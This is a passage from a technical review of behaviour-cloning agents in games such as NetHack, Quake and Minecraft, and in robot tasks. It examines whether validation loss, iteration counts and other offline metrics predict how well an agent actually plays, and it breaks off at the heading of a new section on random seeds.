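### How far the NetHack agents stayed from the expert

NetHack agents consistently played better as their loss fell, but the best one still scored only 45% as much as AutoAscend, the program it copied. Playing as a human monk, it scored 7,784, while AutoAscend averaged 17,274. The previous best agent trained only on recordings scored 4,504.

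More of the same training probably wouldn't close the gap. The estimated minimum loss is 0.11, and the curve relating score to loss predicts a score of about 8,200 there, less than half of AutoAscend's. A direct fit of score against compute levels off even lower, at about 6,500, which the best agent has already passed. These limits are rough, but Tuyls and colleagues also expect the score to level off well below the expert's. In Atari, by contrast, agents reached the expert's score in every game except Space Invaders, where the researchers didn't use a large enough compute budget.

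One possible reason is that AutoAscend tracks much of what has happened in the game, while the Atari experts act on the same images as their clones. Lengthening the NetHack agent's memory lowered its loss considerably, up to a length of about 4,096 steps. Adding the character's inventory to the agent's input also lowered the loss.

Extrapolating from loss to play can go badly wrong. In an earlier version of the study, which has the same title, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) used a different type of network and fitted a simple power law with no ceiling. They used it to estimate the loss needed to score 10,000, their figure for the expert at the time, and the model and dataset sizes needed to reach that loss. They trained a model of roughly that size for 11 days, and it scored 2,740. They suggest that small errors in the exponents grew large when they extended the curves far beyond their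 data.

NetHack scores are an imperfect measure of skill, since a player can score well without coming close to winning. Tuyls and colleagues also chose games that award points fairly often, from every 3 steps on average in Q*bert to every 95 in NetHack. They don't expect scores to rise so smoothly in every game. In a game with a single reward at the end, the loss could fall for a long time before the score changed.

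### Open P2P at four sizes

Yue and colleagues provide similar evidence from commercial 3D games, although it is weaker. They trained their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on different fractions of the data and fitted the curve

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where L is the keyboard perplexity on test recordings and D is the number of training frames. At 30 million frames this gives 1.146, and at 500 million it gives 1.129. Nearly 17 times as much data removes about half of the distance to the floor of 1.111. Each doubling of the data reduces the remaining distance by 15%.

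This curve gives no information about play, because the researchers tested play only in models trained on the full dataset. Those models differ in size, and the larger ones generally had a lower test loss. If lower loss means better play, the larger models should also have played better.

The table gives their results in two small games that the researchers built for testing, as means and standard deviations over 16 runs. The Hovercraft result is the time for one lap, and the Simple-FPS result is the number of hits on the enemy minus the number received. The last column gives the average number of faults, such as walking into walls, missing targets and standing idle, in 18 videos per model of DOOM and Quake. The raters who counted them didn't know which model was playing.

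| Parameters | Hovercraft, seconds (lower is better) | Simple-FPS (higher is better) | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

The largest model has the best average in every column, but in the two small games the differences between models are small compared with the spread between runs. In Hovercraft, it was 4.3 seconds faster than the smallest model, with a 95% interval from 0.6 seconds slower to 9.2 seconds faster. In Simple-FPS, its lead was 1.3 hits, with an interval from −2.6 to 5.2. Reliably detecting a difference of 1.3 hits would have required about 260 runs per model.

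There is better evidence that the largest model was more consistent. Its lap times varied a third as much as the smallest model's, and with 16 runs each, that difference is unlikely to be chance. The fault counts also separate the two smaller models from the two larger ones fairly clearly. But they don't measure progress, so an agent could avoid many of these faults while going the wrong way.

### Scaling a recipe and changing it

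These results make more sense if we separate changes in scale from changes in the training objective, the inputs, the type of network or the source of the recordings. When researchers only add data, parameters or computing, loss and play usually improve together. When they change any of the other factors, the relationship between loss and play can change too, and a lower loss may come with worse play.

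The Playroom study fits this reading well. Ranking agents from different recipes by loss gave the wrong order. Abramson and colleagues also trained agents under each recipe, with and without interaction, on fractions of their data from a sixteenth upwards, and each doubling raised scores on the probe tasks by about the same amount. Validation loss normally falls as data grows, so it would probably have ranked the agents correctly within either recipe.

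The evidence on inputs comes mainly from work on causal confusion. Seeing past actions improved offline results but worsened play for both Yue and colleagues' first agent and de Haan and colleagues' Pong agent. A new input doesn't always make play worse. AutoAscend uses the list of items and its record of earlier events, so adding them to a NetHack agent should improve both its predictions and its play. But Tuyls and colleagues measured only the loss when they added these inputs, so the effect on play remains unknown.

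Changes to the data can also make losses hard to compare. In their 2020 benchmark of cloned agents in 12 games, Kanervisto and colleagues pointed out that people take time to react, so the action stored with an image is often a response to an earlier one. Researchers can correct for this by pairing each image with a slightly later action, but the agent then has different actions to predict, so its losses before and after the correction can't be compared. DAgger also changes the data, and in Loós's card game it altered the win rate but left accuracy almost the same.

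The case is weakest for the type of network. The NetHack agent from 2024 scored 7,784 as a human monk, and the one from 2023 scored 5,218 after learning from about twice as many recorded steps. But the researchers had changed the inputs as well as the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. It is also hard to separate scaling from a change in design. For example, the 300-million-parameter version of Open P2P has 20 layers, while the 600-million-parameter version has nine wider ones.

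Even within one recipe, a lower loss is evidence of better play only in conditions similar to those in the validation recordings. Codevilla and colleagues trained driving policies with the same recipe on ten times as much data, and the policies became much worse at driving in a new town with new weather.

### What else could link loss and play

Even when loss and play improve together, the lower loss may not cause the better play. A larger NetHack dataset contains more examples of rare emergencies, and an agent that has learned from them will survive longer. The same dataset improves the agent's predictions of ordinary moves, which account for most of the loss. Loss and score would then be strongly correlated even if better predictions of ordinary moves did not raise the score.

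Comparing models trained with equal compute helps to test this explanation. Models larger than the best one learned from less data and had a higher loss and a lower score, which fits the explanation. But smaller models also had a higher loss and a lower score, even though they learned from more data. The amount of data therefore can't be the only cause. The small models presumably lacked the capacity to use the extra data.

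Open P2P trained all four model sizes on the same data, so the amount of data can't explain why the larger models played better. Size could still have improved play and loss in separate ways. For example, the larger models had higher causality scores, so their actions may have depended more on what was on the screen.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the loss with data and model size fixed, or vary the amount of data with the loss fixed. One study of robot policies separates data volume from loss, but none of these game studies does.

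The distinction matters most when someone lowers the loss without scaling anything. Loós did this with an early version of the card-game clone, trained on 800 games. Early stopping and other standard measures against overfitting reduced the validation loss from 1.57 to 0.91, but accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. The loss fell mostly because the network became less confident when it was wrong, and a bot that always takes the network's most likely action would have matched the teacher about as often as before.

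## What do a flat validation loss and a high iteration count say about the agent?

The validation loss of a game agent usually falls steeply at the start of training and then flattens. A flat curve may mean the policy already predicts the players' actions as well as its input allows. But the curve can also flatten because the network is too small, because each update has become too small or too noisy to help, or because the policy is now improving on moments too rare to affect the average. How well the agent plays can differ greatly depending on which of these is the cause.

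### The part of the loss that training can't remove

Suppose p(a | o) is the fraction of players who would take action a after seeing observation o, and π(a | o) is the policy's probability for that action. The expected cross-entropy is the sum of two terms:

−Σ p ln π = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/π)

The sums run over the possible actions. The first term on the right is the entropy of the players' choices, which measures how unpredictable they are to someone who sees only o. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the players and the policy. Training can reduce only the divergence, so a perfect imitator, whose divergence is zero, still has a loss equal to the entropy.

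At a fork where players go left and right equally often, the entropy is 0.69. A policy that gives "left" a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 1.20 there, and the extra 0.51 is divergence.

A loss curve shows only the sum of the players' entropy and the policy's divergence from them. If it levels off at 0.75, the policy could be an almost perfect imitator of players whose entropy is 0.74, or a poor imitator of players whose entropy is 0.40. Even the floor that Yue and colleagues estimated for Open P2P includes any divergence that a network of that size would still have with unlimited data.

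The floor also depends on the input. A policy that receives the player's last action as input has a lower floor than one that doesn't, so its curve can flatten at a lower loss even if it responds less to the screen.

The loss curve also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Malyshau lowered it from 0.0003 to 0.00003 over the Quake run, so by the end each update moved the weights about a tenth as far as at the start. The curve would therefore tend to flatten even if the policy still had a lot to learn.

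### Two decisive frames in a thousand

In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, 998 show the player doing something routine, such as running down a corridor, and the policy has a loss of 0.20 on each. The other two show the player doing something that decides the game, such as pressing a button that opens the exit, and the policy has a loss of 3.0 on each. Further training could produce either model A, which improves only on the decisive frames, or model B, which improves only on the routine ones.

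| | Loss, routine frames | Loss, decisive frames | Mean loss | Chance of getting both decisive frames right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.206 | 0.25% |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 82% |
| Model B | 0.18 | 3.0 | 0.186 | 0.25% |

The figures in the last column hold if the agent samples its actions and only the player's action is right. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.1), or 0.905, for each frame, so the agent gets both frames right 0.905², or 82%, of the time. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.05, so the agent gets both frames right once in 400 attempts.

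Model B has the lower loss but is no better at the decisive moments than before. Model A's mean loss has fallen by only 0.006, or 3%. If the measured loss varies by more than that from one evaluation to the next, the curve will look flat even as Model A goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Real recordings can be even more lopsided. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes the entry that came fifth among 40 participants in the MineRL 2019 competition, which rewarded agents for progress towards finding a diamond in Minecraft. At every step, the policy makes ten separate choices, such as whether to attack, where to turn and what to craft. One choice is what to make at a nearby crafting table, and in 99.96% of the recorded frames the player made nothing there.

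A policy that ignored the screen and always predicted each crafting option with a probability equal to its overall frequency would have a loss of about 0.004 on this choice. The training loss levelled off at about 1.5. If that figure is the sum over all ten choices, learning exactly when to craft a pickaxe could lower it by only about 0.3%, although an agent without a pickaxe can't mine stone or get any further.

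The policy can learn some rare actions. Crafting a wooden pickaxe makes up about 0.01% of the data, yet the agents consistently gave it a probability above 50% when they had the materials. They could also gather wood and make a crafting table, but they rarely placed it, even when they needed it for the next item. When Kanervisto and colleagues replaced the agents' crafting decisions with fixed rules, the average rewards of three agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. Giving rare actions more weight in the loss did not help, and neither did discarding some of the frames that contained only common actions.

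### A halved loss in a driving simulator

Much of the drop in loss can come from routine moments in real training runs as well. Kieto trained the simulated car's policy for 53 epochs but released the checkpoint from epoch 10. Validation loss averaged 0.00153 in epoch 10 and 0.00070 in epochs 50 to 53, so it more than halved after the released checkpoint. Kieto also reports the squared error separately for each direction of travel.

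| Direction | Share of the data | Error × 1,000, epoch 10 | Error × 1,000, epochs 50–53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 89.5% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Left | 5.9% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Right | 4.7% | 1.57 | 0.83 |

The straight sections account for about 92% of the improvement when weighted by their share of the data. The error on left turns hardly changed. Kieto also measured how well the policy detects turns, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted turns that were real with the share of real turns that the policy predicted. The score rose only from 0.78 to 0.82.

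Nobody knows whether the later checkpoints drive better. The epoch-10 policy did the hours of collision-free driving, and Kieto reports no comparison with the epoch-50 policy. The validation data came from later parts of the same drives as the training data, so some of the fall in loss may come from the policy learning those routes. A later checkpoint might also drive more smoothly on straight roads but no better at junctions.

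More training did not always improve the model in this run. Shortly after epoch 10, the validation loss jumped to 37 times its previous level and the F1 score for turns fell to zero. Both took until about epoch 20 to recover, and Kieto did not investigate the cause. A checkpoint from the worst of this period would have had more training than the released one but would have detected no turns.

### Longer training in Quake

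Malyshau's Quake project tests more directly whether extra training improves play. DINOv3, an existing image network with 28.7 million parameters, turns each screen image into 41 tokens. Malyshau trained only a small transformer with 11 million parameters, which predicts the player's inputs from these tokens. The whole training run took 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This excludes computing the image tokens in advance, which would take an estimated 23 hours on a graphics processor.

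To measure progress, Malyshau placed 15 points along the route through the level, from 0 at the start to 14 at the exit. A rollout's score is the highest-numbered point the player comes close to. The game pauses while the policy calculates each action, and the policy samples its key presses. In the first batch of 20 rollouts, the median score was 5 and the best was 9. In a second batch, the median was 6 and the best was 7. The player died in 33 of the 40 rollouts.

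Malyshau then changed one aspect of the training at a time and compared the variants by their F1 score for predicting which keys the player is holding. *Cortex* gives no validation losses for these variants. The iteration counts below for the longer runs are calculated from the number of examples and the batch size of 16.

| Training | Iterations | F1 on held-out recordings | Scores in four rollouts |
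|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30,000 | 0.588 | 6, 4, 4, 7 |
| Four passes through the same examples | about 129,000 | 0.600 | 1, 4, 6, 7 (selected checkpoint); 3, 4, 4, 4 (final) |
| Four times as many different examples | about 129,000 | 0.598 | 4, 5, 4, 2 |
| Eight images as input instead of four | about 32,000 | 0.597 | 2, 4, 4, 7 (selected checkpoint); 5, 4, 2, 4 (final) |

Every change improved prediction slightly without improving the average score. Four rollouts are too few to establish that play got worse. Judging by the spread of the 40 standard rollouts, comparing two sets of four can reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points on the route. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 24 rollouts per variant. The lowest scores do hint at a real decline, because none of the 40 standard rollouts scored below 4, whereas every set of four in the other rows includes at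 least one that did. If the short tests used the same conditions as the full batches, the longer-trained agents were probably less reliable.

Malyshau tested some other variants with 20 rollouts or more. One also received the player's previous keys as input, which were hidden half the time during training to discourage copying. This history made the next key states easier to predict, but play hardly changed. The median score was 5.5 with the history and 5 without it, 17 rollouts included a kill compared with 19 without it, and 16 ended in death compared with 15.

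Another variant received 160 image patches per frame instead of 40. It predicted the recordings better, but only 14 of its 20 rollouts reached the descent behind the first gate, compared with all 20 for the standard agent. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With all 1,000 patches, the agent died in 17 of 40 rollouts instead of 33 and made 77 kills instead of 60, but five rollouts failed to reach the descent. More visual detail therefore made the agent better at surviving and slightly worse at finding its way, a trade-off that a single offline score couldn't have shown.

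Malyshau concludes that these offline measures are unreliable for choosing between versions of this agent, and adds that this doesn't mean better prediction generally leads to worse play.

### Thirty epochs of Minecraft video

At a much larger scale, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an OpenAI agent on about 70,000 hours of public Minecraft video. The videos don't include the players' inputs, so the researchers first trained a separate network to infer them from the frames before and after each moment. This network predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings with known inputs. The researchers then trained a 500-million-parameter policy on the labelled video for 30 epochs, each containing about five billion frames at 20 frames a second. This took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

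They tracked the policy's loss on held-out public videos and on recordings by paid players, which were not in its training data. They also measured what the policy gathered and crafted in 2,500 hour-long games, and how well it played after fine-tuning (further training) on recordings of people building houses.

| Measure | Change over 30 epochs |
|---|---|
| Loss on public video | Falls throughout |
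| Loss on paid players' recordings | Rises after epoch 7 |
| Gathering and crafting without fine-tuning | Level off about a third of the way through |
| Crafting after fine-tuning | Generally keeps improving |

Stopping at epoch 7, when the second loss began to rise, would have missed later gains in crafting, as would stopping around epoch 10, when play without fine-tuning had levelled off. The policy was evidently still learning things that didn't show in its play without fine-tuning. The low loss on public video didn't mean the agent was skilled either. After all 30 epochs, it made one crafting table in about five hours of play, whereas the paid players made more than five an hour. A skilled player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a first crafting table.

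Baker and colleagues also trained two smaller models for 15 epochs each. Before fine-tuning, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, had the highest loss on public video but the lowest on the paid players' recordings, and it played best. After fine-tuning, the order reversed, and the largest model had the lowest loss and played best. The researchers think the larger models had learned visual peculiarities of public video that are absent from the game, and that fine-tuning quickly corrected this. The different lengths of training may also have contributed.

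Loss on the paid players' recordings therefore ranked the three models correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but was misleading about how one model developed over time. Performance has also improved as loss rose elsewhere, including in Cowling's robots and in the language-model agents that *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tested on text-based household tasks. Open P2P's causality score likewise kept rising after the model began to overfit.

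Training loss can also keep falling after an agent's play has stopped improving. In their benchmark of 12 video games, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents until the training loss stopped improving, but the agents' scores did not rise significantly after the first 10% to 50% of that training.

### Play that keeps changing after the loss has settled

The Minecraft competition entry shows how much play can vary late in training. Kanervisto and colleagues trained it for 25 epochs, or about 2.3 million iterations with batches of 32. They later repeated the training six times, three at about the original length and three for longer, and had each agent play 200 games at regular intervals.

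The average reward showed no consistent improvement after two million iterations, but it still moved up and down. Stopping training at one point gave an average reward of 9.5, and stopping at another gave 13.1, 38% more. Rewards for single games had a standard deviation of 10 to 16, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. The gap of 3.6 is therefore larger than sampling error would usually produce. But the researchers chose these two points after seeing the curves, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Most differences between neighbouring checkpoints were not statistically significant.

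Part of the variation comes from the reward, which grows exponentially with each new kind of item. One of the agents with fixed crafting rules scored 291 in each of three games out of 200, which added more than 4 points to its average.

At first, the researchers suspected the order of the training data. The program read consecutive frames from a small number of videos, so successive batches resembled each other and the training loss swung up and down. Drawing each batch from a store of 500,000 mixed frames instead of 10,000 lowered the loss slightly, from 1.544 to 1.505, and cut its standard deviation from 0.114 to 0.028. But the competition score did not improve with the loss. The entry with the large store scored 17.9, and an earlier one without it scored 21.7. Each score came from a single trained agent, so the difference could be chance. Even the smaller standard deviation is nearly five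 times the 0.006 drop between an earlier version of model A and the later one in the example above.

### How noise in training becomes a fall

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied these swings in performance in simulated robots, where they could rule out other explanations. They trained networks to copy an expert at tasks such as walking on two legs (Walker2d). The expert was itself a network that the trained networks could represent, only the starting position in the simulation was random, and there were enough demonstrations to prevent overfitting. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000 steps rose and fell sharply, even from one iteration to the next.

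The cause is gradient noise. Each iteration uses only a small batch of examples, and a different batch would have moved the weights in a slightly different direction. This noise makes the weights jitter, which slightly changes each predicted action. The loss barely changes, but in a rollout an unstable system such as a walking robot can magnify a tiny difference until the robot falls.

Block and colleagues took a checkpoint that walked well and changed its weights in small steps along two directions that training could have taken. The loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped erratically. Larger networks, other architectures, standard protections against overfitting and fresh demonstrations at every iteration did not stop the swings in reward. Much larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them but slowed training.

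The most effective remedy was to average the weights. Alongside the network in training, the program keeps a second set of weights and updates it after each iteration:

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × current weights

An exponential moving average of the weights with γ = 0.01 covers roughly the last 100 iterations, so most of the jitter cancels out. The agent plays with the averaged weights, while training continues with the current ones. Averaging reduced the swings in every setting Block and colleagues tried and never lowered the reward, though in some tasks the swings were already mild.

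They explain the effect with a policy that has a single weight. The agent does well if the weight is within a distance ε of its ideal value and falls off a "cliff" otherwise. Suppose that training examples scatter around the ideal value with a variance of 1, that each iteration moves the weight a tenth of the way towards one example, and that ε is 0.15. After long training, the current weight is over the cliff 51% of the time, and the averaged weight (γ = 0.01) is over it 3% of the time. Yet if the loss is half the squared distance to an example, it averages 0.526 for the current weight and 0.502 for the averaged one. The average loss cannot go below 0.5, because the examples vary. For the current weight, it stays at 0.526 with more iterations unless the steps become smaller.

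In the more recent *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a 4.1-billion-parameter policy to move a chess king between named squares with a simulated robot arm. They tested each version in 1,000 trials, which gives a precise success rate. All the versions below learned from the same 10,000 demonstrations.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Constant learning rate, about 149,000 iterations | 29% |
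| Constant learning rate, 165,000 iterations | 49% |
| Averaged weights, 165,000 iterations | 57% |
| Learning rate lowered to zero over the last tenth, 165,000 iterations | 60% |

At a constant learning rate, the success rate did not rise steadily with more iterations. The last version started from the checkpoint in the first row and more than doubled that checkpoint's success rate with 10% more training. Kripner and Straka ran each configuration once, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But they tested each version in 1,000 trials, and the differences between the first, second and last rows are far larger than the error in measuring success.

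Cowling's results on a real robot are harder to interpret. Cowling compared 11 pairs of policies trained on the same data, one with averaged weights and one without. Within each pair, the validation losses differed by at most 3%. For one type of policy, the arm started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts with averaging and in 2 of 20 without, a difference that the validation losses did not reflect. The other types behaved about the same with or without averaging. Cowling trained the two members of each pair separately, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference.

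Foster and colleagues, however, found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that validation loss was an excellent guide to reward on Walker2d when they trained with log loss. It was less reliable with squared error: some policies with about the same loss earned very different rewards. Policies that predict keys and clicks might therefore suffer less from this problem than those that predict mouse movement as a distance. But the Minecraft entry predicted only discrete choices, including for the camera, and its rewards still varied from checkpoint to checkpoint.

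### What an iteration count can indicate

The training runs in this section differ so much in batch size and data that their iteration counts are hardly comparable.

| Agent | Iterations | Batch size | Examples processed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malyshau, Quake | 32,320 | 16 | 0.5 million | One, through 3% of the examples |
| Kieto, driving | 21,750 | 409 | 8.9 million | 53 |
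| Kripner and Straka, chess | 165,000 | 32 | 5.3 million | One |
| Kanervisto and colleagues, Minecraft | 2.3 million | 32 | 74 million | 25 |

Kieto's run has the fewest iterations but the most passes through its data. Epochs aren't a common measure across the runs either, because one epoch may be a few hours of driving or 70,000 hours of Minecraft. Pearce and Zhu trained their Counter-Strike models for 10 to 30 epochs and tracked progress by having the models play every two epochs.

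A higher iteration count also doesn't mean a better agent when the training differs. Malyshau tested the smallest version of Open P2P in Quake too, using a checkpoint from iteration 500,000. Its median score on the route was 1, compared with 5 and 6 for Malyshau's own agent at iteration 30,000. This isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, because Open P2P had learned dozens of games and Malyshau's agent only one, and Open P2P had only five rollouts. Still, ranking the agents by iteration count would have given the opposite order.

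The iteration count is more useful within a single recipe. In Kripner and Straka's experiment, no policy trained for fewer than about 4,000 iterations succeeded, whatever the size of its dataset. A low count can therefore be a good reason to expect failure, once someone has measured play at several counts for that recipe. Someone relying on an offline score would have expected otherwise, because the policy's accuracy at predicting the stage of the move, such as gripping or placing the king, was already close to its final value by iteration 4,000.

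The iteration count and the size of the dataset can also be used together to work out what is limiting an agent. At 9,000 iterations, Kripner and Straka's policies succeeded about equally often with 1,000 demonstrations (10%) and with 10,000 (11%), because neither had yet made a full pass through its data. More training would have helped at that point, but more recordings would have made no difference. By 165,000 iterations, the success rates were 32% and 60%, and the policy with 1,000 demonstrations was now limited by the size of its dataset.

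In this experiment, repeated passes through only 100 demonstrations raised success from zero to 10% over the full 165,000 iterations. In Malyshau's Quake tests, three further passes through the same examples brought no visible benefit, so the number of passes that helps in one task is a poor guide to how many will help in another.

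## Can validation loss choose between checkpoints, random seeds and models?

A training run produces many checkpoints, and each new seed, dataset or network design adds more. In supervised learning, researchers usually keep the model with the lowest validation loss. Robotics researchers have tested this rule more directly than the game studies above, by computing the loss of many policies and then running them all. Their results are relevant to games because their robots also learn by behaviour cloning, usually from people steering them by remote control, and also meet situations that their own mistakes create. But robot movements are continuous, while game agents mostly press keys, and a typical robot task in these studies is short and ends in a clear success or failure.

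### The checkpoint with the lowest loss

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, introduced a widely used set of robot tasks called robomimic. In simulation, they could afford to test policies throughout training. For policies that received object positions as numbers, they ran 50 rollouts every 50 epochs, which gave 40 success rates per training run. They then compared the best checkpoint in each run with the one that had the lowest validation loss and with the last one. Both rules picked policies whose success rates were 10% to 100% below the best. (Cowling cites this result as 50% to 100% "on the robot", but the original range is wider and comes from simulation.)

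These validation sets contained 10% of the recordings. Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether a larger set would help by holding out 30% and training new policies for two of the harder tasks, with three seeds each.

| Task | Success, best checkpoint | Success, lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Place a square nut on a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 64.0% | 0.7% |

Validation loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000. It then rose, often substantially, while the success rate kept improving. Stopping training at the lowest loss would have produced a policy that had barely begun to succeed at the task.

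The best checkpoint's score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 40 noisy measurements. If all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 75%, the highest score from 50 rollouts each would average about 87%. Other papers also report the maximum, including *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), which tests checkpoints every 25 epochs from the same 50 starting positions. Reporting the maximum could explain some of the smaller gaps that Mandlekar and colleagues found, but not a fall from 80.7% to 2.7%. Success also changed sharply from one tested epoch to the next, which is consistent with the gradient noise described earlier, so the result of any rule that picks a single checkpoint depends partly on chance.

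The way these policies choose actions may explain part of the rise in loss. They describe each movement with several bell curves, each with a centre and a width. The loss depends on both, but in rollouts the researchers shrank the widths almost to zero, so the robot moved to one of the centres. For example, if a single bell curve has its centre 0.1 away from the demonstrated action and a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, the loss is −0.88. (The loss can be negative because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.) If the policy becomes overconfident and the width falls to 0.02, the loss rises to 9.5, but the robot moves exactly as before. The same can happen in a game if the agent always takes its most likely action, because a change in its confidence can raise the loss without changing which action it takes.

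Cowling describes a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Barannikov with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. The validation loss of one type of policy, Diffusion Policy, rose while its success in simulation improved. The loss of another type, ACT, changed by only 2% while its success rose by more than 15%.

Validation loss is sometimes more helpful than this. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, trained policies for eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each and saved 12 checkpoints per run. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on ten held-out demonstrations was the best one in 31% of runs, against about 8% for a random pick. The average rank correlation between loss and success was 0.52, where 1 means that the loss put the checkpoints in exactly the right order. But the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.93, so the rule worked far better on some tasks than on others.

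The result also depended on the validation recordings. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with successful rollouts by a policy, the correlation fell to −0.10. With successful rollouts that contained added noise, it fell to −0.47, so ranking by loss tended to put the worse checkpoints first. The checkpoints were the same each time, and all three sets of recordings showed the task done successfully.

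### Choosing training settings and methods

Researchers also use prediction error to choose settings such as the learning rate and network size. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five involving walking or running and four involving a robot hand. Each task had a score, but the researchers hid it when choosing settings because someone who has only recordings often has no score.

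They compared behaviour cloning with two methods that also let the agent practise in the simulator. For each method and task, they drew 100 random combinations of settings and trained an agent on each with five seeds. They then imitated a researcher with a smaller budget:

1. Draw 25 of the 100 combinations at random.
2. Pick the agent that does best on some substitute for the score.
3. Look up the score that this agent really earned.
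4. Repeat this 20 times for each seed.

One substitute was the squared error of the agent's actions on the recordings. Another was state divergence, which measures how far the situations an agent reaches in its own rollouts differ from those in the demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of situations into the other. State divergence requires rollouts but no score or human judge.

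For all three methods, state divergence was the best substitute, and the agents it selected scored about as well as the demonstrator. Action error did worse, though for some combinations of method and task it still selected agents with at least 75% of the demonstrator's score. Computing the error on held-out rather than training demonstrations made little difference. This suggests that overfitting wasn't the main problem, although the validation sets had only five demonstrations each, which may have made them less reliable. Neither the training nor the held-out demonstrations contained the situations that the agents' own actions led to.

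Action error also favoured behaviour cloning in comparisons between methods, because behaviour cloning minimises it directly. When Hussenot and colleagues used action error to choose both the method and its settings, the selected agents performed about as well as cloned ones, even where another method was better. This resembles the Playroom result, where agents that had also trained by interaction predicted people's actions worse but followed instructions better.

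Another option is to choose settings on a task that has a score and reuse them on one that doesn't. This worked less well than measuring state divergence on the task itself. On a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the demonstrator, cloning on the simulated humanoid scored 65% with settings chosen on that task, but only 25% with settings chosen on a door-opening task. A developer who tunes an agent on one game and then trains it on another also risks using settings that suit the new game poorly.

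State divergence is harder to use in games than in these simulations, because the simulations provide a complete list of positions and speeds to compare, whereas a game agent usually has only images. Comparing images requires turning them into numbers that reflect what matters in the game, and Hussenot and colleagues did not test this.

### One task, four types of policy

Cowling's 2026 study compares error with success on a real robot. Its design separates the effect of more data from the effect of better predictions. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the rest. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones.

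| Policy | What its loss measures | Steps ahead used for action error |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Absolute error of the predicted actions | 100 |
| Diffusion Policy | Error in predicting the noise added to demonstrated actions | 24 |
| SmolVLA | Error in the direction from a noisy action to the clean one | 50 |
| π0.5 | The same as for SmolVLA | 50 |

ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained only on the ball task, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained weights. The main analysis covers 930 rollouts from 82 checkpoints. Each rollout began from one of ten standard ball placements and had a 30-second time limit.

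More demonstrations helped every type of model. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. Action error on the held-out recordings fell by 31% to 40% as the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200. Within each type, then, checkpoints with lower error generally did better on the robot.

But the number of demonstrations could produce this pattern by itself. To check, Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its type and number of demonstrations. In these simulations, the error could help predict success only by reflecting the amount of data. The table compares the simulated rank correlations with the real ones. A value of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Some of the Diffusion Policy models learned from trimmed recordings, which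 leave out the idle moments before the person first moved the arm.

| Policy | Checkpoints | Error against success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
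| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The real correlations are close to the simulated ones. The number of demonstrations a policy had learned from was as good a predictor of its success as its measured error was. The correlations in the last column are all weak, and none is statistically significant.

Cowling also measured where the balls lay, which helps to explain why error follows the amount of data so closely. The green ball in a typical held-out recording was 19 millimetres from the nearest one in training with 12 demonstrations, and 5 millimetres with 200. More recordings made the held-out situations more similar to those in training, as extra recordings of the same level would in a game. The two placements with the lowest success rates were also the two furthest from any ball in the 12-demonstration set, but ten placements are too few to separate the effect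 of distance from that of other differences between them.

The result affects how we should interpret scaling studies of game agents. In NetHack and Atari, loss and score improved together as Tuyls and colleagues added data and parameters. Even a strong correlation of this kind can be useless for choosing between two agents trained at the same scale. Their comparisons within a fixed compute budget partly address this problem, but they compared models of different sizes, not different seeds.

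### Policies that differ only in seed

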